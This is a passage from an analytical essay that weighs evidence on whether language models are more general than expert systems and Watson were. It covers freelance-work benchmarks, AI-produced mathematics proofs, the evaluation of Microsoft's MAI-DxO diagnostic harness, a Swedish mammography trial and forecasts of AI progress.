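Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. This would matter a great deal if the models had been unable to do the work, but he notes that AI projects often fail for the same non-technical reasons as other software projects, as MD Anderson's Watson project largely did. The figure also dates from 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

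Besides brittleness and the cost of upkeep, Senator faults expert systems for lacking common sense, handling incomplete information poorly and being unable to learn. Language models have far more common sense than MYCIN, and they can usually respond sensibly to an incomplete description. They share the inability to learn to some extent, because a model's weights don't normally change as people use it. Like R1, it improves only when its developers do more work on it. Brittleness is harder to judge, because the limits of a language model's competence are much less obvious than those of a program with a list of 120 organisms.

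One of his lessons from the 1980s is that an AI technique is often most useful as a component of a larger application. He also argues that companies should start from a business problem rather than look for a use for a technology. This seems like sound advice about products, but we can infer less from it about generality than we once could. An expert system that checked computer orders could only be a component of an application that handled computer orders, whereas the same language model can be a component of a legal database, a children's game and a hospital's records system.

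Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, people learn what the technology can do and the boom subsides slowly. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s. He hopes for realism, but does not rule out that larger versions of current models will reach human-level general intelligence.

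His comparison is mainly about expectations and money, and he deliberately leaves aside whether the models can reason. It gives investors a reason for caution but can't show that the models are narrow, since the internet remained just as general a technology after share prices collapsed in 2000.

### One model, many kinds of work

EMYCIN needed a new knowledge base for each subject, and DeepMind had to retrain AlphaZero for each game. A single language model can now answer questions about a tax return, a Python error and a rash without anyone adding to the model between questions. By the standard that GPS failed, this is a large gain in generality, even if some of the answers are wrong.

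Doing paid work is a harder test than answering questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in trades that included architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent succeeded if judges considered its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

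By Wilson's formula, a success rate of 41.3% on 240 projects is compatible with a true rate of 35% to 48%, so luck cannot account for the rise. The projects are also good evidence of usefulness, because they came from clients who needed the work done. But the overall rate doesn't show how evenly the successes are spread across trades. A model could score about 41% by succeeding on two in five projects in every trade, or on nearly all projects in some trades and none in the rest. Only the first would be breadth in the sense that matters here, and telling the two apart would require separate scores for each trade.

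Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can go beyond what people have written down. Watson usually needed a document that contained the answer, and no such document exists for an open conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

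OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts that month, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, which is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. The single prompts matter as much for judging generality, because they suggest that people did little to prepare the model for each problem, unlike the builders of GPS.

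This is breadth within mathematics. A program can check a formal proof, much as the rules of a game always determined whether AlphaZero had won, so developers can give a model a lot of practice with reliable feedback. Nobody can check advice to a patient so quickly. The proofs are therefore better evidence of how well models do other work that software can check, such as some programming, than of how well they do medicine.

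The results also come from different systems. OpenAI had not released the model behind the manuscripts, and a model from Anthropic has the best freelance score. Adding the results together would repeat the mistake of treating chess engines and translation programs as one flexible machine. Each model is still far broader than anything in the earlier families, but the evidence for that is what each model does by itself.

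### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a harness for general-purpose language models. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an early version and the test they built for it.

The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, drawn from the same long-running series that supplied INTERNIST-I's test cases. MAI-DxO begins with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when MAI-DxO asks for it. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help.

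In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The others argue against the leading diagnosis, look for cheaper tests and check for errors.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

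A third model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians checked 112 of its grades and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the grades were too strict. They also reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, found problems with eight and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

### What the scores support

In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 was too few to support broad conclusions. The objection about numbers is weaker, because the physicians made 764 diagnoses between them and even the best got only 41% right. The objection about textbooks was fair, although Nori and colleagues imposed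 the ban because a physician with a search engine might have found the published case.

Microsoft's later study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly answers the objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. The study also added more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. That 33-point lead is smaller than the 47-point lead over physicians with reference materials on the complex cases, but it is still large.

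The table applies the tests from the previous section to MAI-DxO.

| Test | MAI-DxO so far |
|---|---|
| Same cases given to human doctors | Passed against generalists working alone; not run against specialists or teams |
| Cases the builders did not pick | Passed for the hard cases, which are a consecutive series |
| Harness removed | Passed; most of the score remained |
| Cases published after the model's training | Largely passed in 2025; needs repeating for each newer model |
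| Patients with nothing seriously wrong | Not run on the hard cases |
| Real patients | Planned at a Boston hospital |
| Patient outcomes | Not run |

Without the harness, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right in 2025, with only a short prompt explaining how to ask questions and order tests. The standard panel raised this to 81.9%. That gain was not statistically significant, but the panel cut the average cost of tests by 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735. On its own, o3 beat the physicians by almost 59 points, compared with 62 for MAI-DxO. The physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, but the models did slightly better on those than on the full set.

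The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. The pattern seems to have continued in the 2026 study. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system's gains were limited in emergency cases.

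Nori and colleagues write that language models combine "the generalist's range with specialists' depth". This closely resembles a claim that a collaborator of IBM's made for Watson after the quiz, but the evidence for it is much better. A model that nobody had built for diagnosis worked through hundreds of cases from across medicine, whereas an expert system could not diagnose anything without its rules.

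The claim of depth still needs a comparison with specialists, who usually handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on where people would use it. A rural clinic with one generalist could reasonably care most about the comparison with generalists that Microsoft has already made, while a teaching hospital would want to know how MAI-DxO compares with its own specialists.

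Nori and colleagues guarded against memorisation by holding back their 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the others. But a model with more recent training data may have seen the same cases, so testers need new ones for each generation of models.

None of the 304 hard cases involves a healthy patient, so they can't measure false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease, and MAI-DxO correctly diagnoses 83% of them. If it also names a serious disease for 10% of the healthy patients, it will correctly diagnose about 17 people and raise 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven will be real. If it does so for 1% of healthy patients, its score on the hard cases will still be 83%, but it will raise only about ten false alarms, and most alarms will be real.

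The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), goes well beyond these results if readers take it to describe MAI-DxO. The study measured only diagnosis, which is a small part of medicine, and every patient was simulated. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, more cautiously called the result a step towards medical superintelligence, which is a forecast that the study neither confirms nor refutes.

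Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, though EconoTimes gives no start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This should show whether MAI-DxO can get the important details from someone who doesn't know which ones matter. But if the physicians' opinions are the only standard, the study will have the same weakness as the research on Watson for Oncology, because when the system and a physician disagree, the results won't show which was right. The researchers could avoid this by following patients until the diagnosis is clear.

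### A randomised trial in real care

Stronger medical evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the others, an AI program scored the scans for risk, and radiologists used the scores to decide which scans needed a second reader.

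Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings, including some the radiologists had missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but even with 106,000 women in the trial, that difference could be due to chance. The trial has not yet shown that AI reduces deaths, but it measured outcomes for real patients under normal working conditions.

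A hospital has much better evidence for buying the mammography program than for buying MAI-DxO, but the mammography program does only one job, so it isn't general. MAI-DxO's results are better evidence of breadth, because its cases range across medicine and the underlying models can also write code or translate a letter. A system's usefulness is separate from its generality, and a medical trial mostly tests usefulness.

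### Forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that forecasters had mostly underestimated AI progress. Someone who had learned only from expert systems and Watson would have expected the opposite. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

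| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, by human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
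| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most people did. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. He had not known whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. Under steady exponential growth, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

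On that scale, the rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in thirteen months. The score can't keep doubling for long, since one more doubling would take it to 83% and another past 100%. Todd's point is most useful when a test is new and every system still scores close to zero. In 2025, for example, a reader could easily have taken 2.5% as a sign that AI was years away from doing freelance work.

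"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close for that year. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, which is higher than Todd predicted for a year later. The survey forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. The biggest errors in Todd's review seem to come from forecasts that looked further ahead.

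Most of these measures concern mathematics, programming or revenue, so they are better evidence of speed than of breadth. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The lack of a large effect could mean that the models are still too unreliable for most jobs, or that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. The forecasts don't show which explanation is right, but they do weaken the argument that today's models will disappoint because expert systems and Watson did. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.
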